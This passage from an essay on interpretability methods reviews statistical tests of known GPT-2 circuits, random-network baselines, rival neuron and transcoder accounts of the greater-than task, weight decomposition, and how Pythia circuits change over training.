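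This argument doesn't yet support Balogh's claim, because neither preprint tests whether patching the 27 neurons has the effects the program predicts. Even with the unit fixed, Balogh could still choose other parts of the program, such as the threshold for counting a neuron as active, the division into tiers and the wording of the labels.

### Statistical tests of known circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* sets three strict tests for a circuit. On a random example, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as the full model is to outscore the circuit. Once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's score should be statistically independent of the full model's score. Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

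The researchers tested two circuits compiled from known programs and four that others had found in trained models. One of the four handles induction (continuing a repeated sequence), and another predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. The other two, both from GPT-2 Small, are the Mary and John circuit and a circuit for the "greater-than" task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer numbers above 32.

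| Circuit | Performs like the full model | Nothing relevant left after removal | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The removal test is the most relevant to rival explanations, because a second mechanism that could do the task alone would show up in the model's scores after the circuit is removed. Both circuits from GPT-2 Small failed this test, so such a mechanism may exist. The researchers could also remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections without making it less faithful, so the circuit was much larger than necessary.

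These circuits are still far from arbitrary. Both circuits from GPT-2 Small were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. On the first two tests, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. A circuit passes if the researchers find no significant difference or dependence, and they didn't study how often the tests would miss a real one.

### The dead salmon and the random network

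In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "brain activity" that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. In its demonstration, a BERT model with random weights processes 300 film reviews, and some measurements of the model's internal activity correlate with whether the review is positive.

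A standard correction for multiple tests would remove those correlations, but not a result that is far above chance yet no better than a random network would produce. Suppose a search for a "program" finds neurons that score 0.8 on a measure where chance is 0.5. If the same search in 20 random networks finds neurons that score between 0.75 and 0.85, the 0.8 is not evidence that training produced the program.

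The paper therefore recommends comparing a method's findings with its results on randomised networks. Researchers can randomise all the weights, randomise only one block, or use a partly trained copy of the model, depending on which alternative explanation they need to rule out. With B random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so getting below 0.05 requires at least 20. Balogh's untrained control doesn't meet this standard because Balogh did not repeat the search for the best neurons in that control.

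The paper calls comparisons with random networks a low bar. They can show that a finding depends on training, but not that it is the only explanation of what the trained network does. If training produces two mechanisms that are each sufficient, an explanation based on either one will beat the random networks. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that the evidence can't separate, rather than choosing one arbitrarily. It also recommends more targeted interventions, which may show where the explanations differ.

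### Two accounts of "greater than"

Researchers have used two different kinds of unit to explain how GPT-2 Small performs the greater-than task. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) used MLP neurons. According to Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, they found that certain neurons together lower the scores of years before the start year and raise those of later years.

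Goodfire, an interpretability company, used a cross-layer transcoder instead. This is an auxiliary network that takes the input of an MLP layer, represents it with a few active features, and uses them to predict the output of that MLP and all later ones. Goodfire's has 589,824 features. The researchers selected the features that most influenced the model's output on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", then measured how much each one directly raised or lowered the model's score for every possible end year, given different start years.

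Some of these features behaved differently from the neurons. One in layer 8 promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, with no clear dependence on the start year, so it would promote "62" even after a start year of 90. Another was active only for start years from 6 to 14 and promoted end years from about 10 to 30. Goodfire also found features that track whether a number is odd or even, which it describes as surprising.

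The two accounts may be closer than this suggests. A neuron always writes the same output vector, and so does a transcoder feature if we add up its outputs to all layers. The start year changes only how strongly the unit writes, so a unit that promotes 62 after one start year can't strongly suppress it after another, though GELU's small negative values allow a slight reversal. By this measure, only a group of units can compare two years. For example, if one unit is active for start years in the 20s and promotes years from 30 onwards, and another is active for start years in the 60s and promotes years from 70 onwards, together they favour later years in both cases.

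The method of selection may explain some of the remaining difference. Goodfire chose its features on one prompt with the start year 11, while Hanna and colleagues combined results from many prompts. A fairer comparison would select both sets of units on the same prompts, then use each account to predict the effect of an intervention new to both. Until someone does this, the two accounts show that the choice of unit affects what a researcher finds, but not that one of them is wrong.

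### Dividing up the weights

Neurons and transcoder features divide up activations, but Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) divide up the weights in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split each weight matrix into simple pieces, each the product of a column and a row, and train a second network to estimate which pieces matter for a given token. W_proj is a sum of 3,072 such pieces, one for each neuron's output vector, but the method can choose other pieces if they describe the computation better. In attention layers, it finds some that span several heads.

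The pieces must add up to the original weights, but an extra term makes up any difference, so the exact sum is not evidence for the division, as with Balogh's tiers. The evidence has to come from ablation, under an unusually strict standard: as few pieces as possible should matter for each token, and removing any combination of the others, wholly or in part, should leave the output unchanged.

Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both might look unimportant in an ordinary ablation. Removing only one changes the logit by 5, so both count as important under the stricter standard. There are too many combinations of pieces to test them all, so the method searches for the ones whose removal changes the model's output most, and trains the pieces so that removing those combinations changes it less.

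Braun and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They report that the pieces are about as interpretable as transcoders and offer a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active pieces. They also used the pieces to edit how the model predicts emoticons. The stricter test should eliminate some rival accounts, but it doesn't prove that only one remains. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that a simple piece can probably be defined in several ways, and a different definition could give a different division.

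The method could help test the claim about layer 11, as researchers have already applied an earlier version to a single layer of GPT-2 Small. If dividing layer 11 this way produced pieces that closely matched N2123 or the consensus neurons, that would be evidence for those units that doesn't depend on assuming neurons are special.

### The same algorithm with different parts

As it trains, a model can also replace the parts that carry out an algorithm. Tigges and colleagues examined this in Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 began copying the correct name in the Mary and John task after about 4 billion tokens, then abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" stopped doing this and a head in the last layer took over. The model's performance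 on the tasks remained stable.

To find out whether the algorithm had also changed, the researchers divided the Mary and John circuit into three steps. At each stage of training, they considered all the heads that could influence a step and measured what share of their total effect came from the heads the algorithm assigns to it. The shares were generally above 50 per cent and did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed function. The same algorithm also accounted for much of the behaviour in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, though the types of head involved differed slightly.

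Some of this stability follows from the method. At each stage, the researchers included only heads that behaved roughly as the algorithm requires, so they were bound to find such heads if any existed. The result is still informative, because the shares could have fallen if the model had switched to another algorithm. But it covers only one task and only attention heads. For neurons, the closest evidence is from subject-verb agreement, where one Pythia model relearned the behaviour with an almost entirely new set of neurons.

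A claim that some neuron plays a particular role can remain true even after a specific neuron stops playing it. For example, many models at different stages of training could have a neuron in the last layer that is active when most of the usually active ones are inactive, whereas a claim about N2123 applies only to one set of weights.
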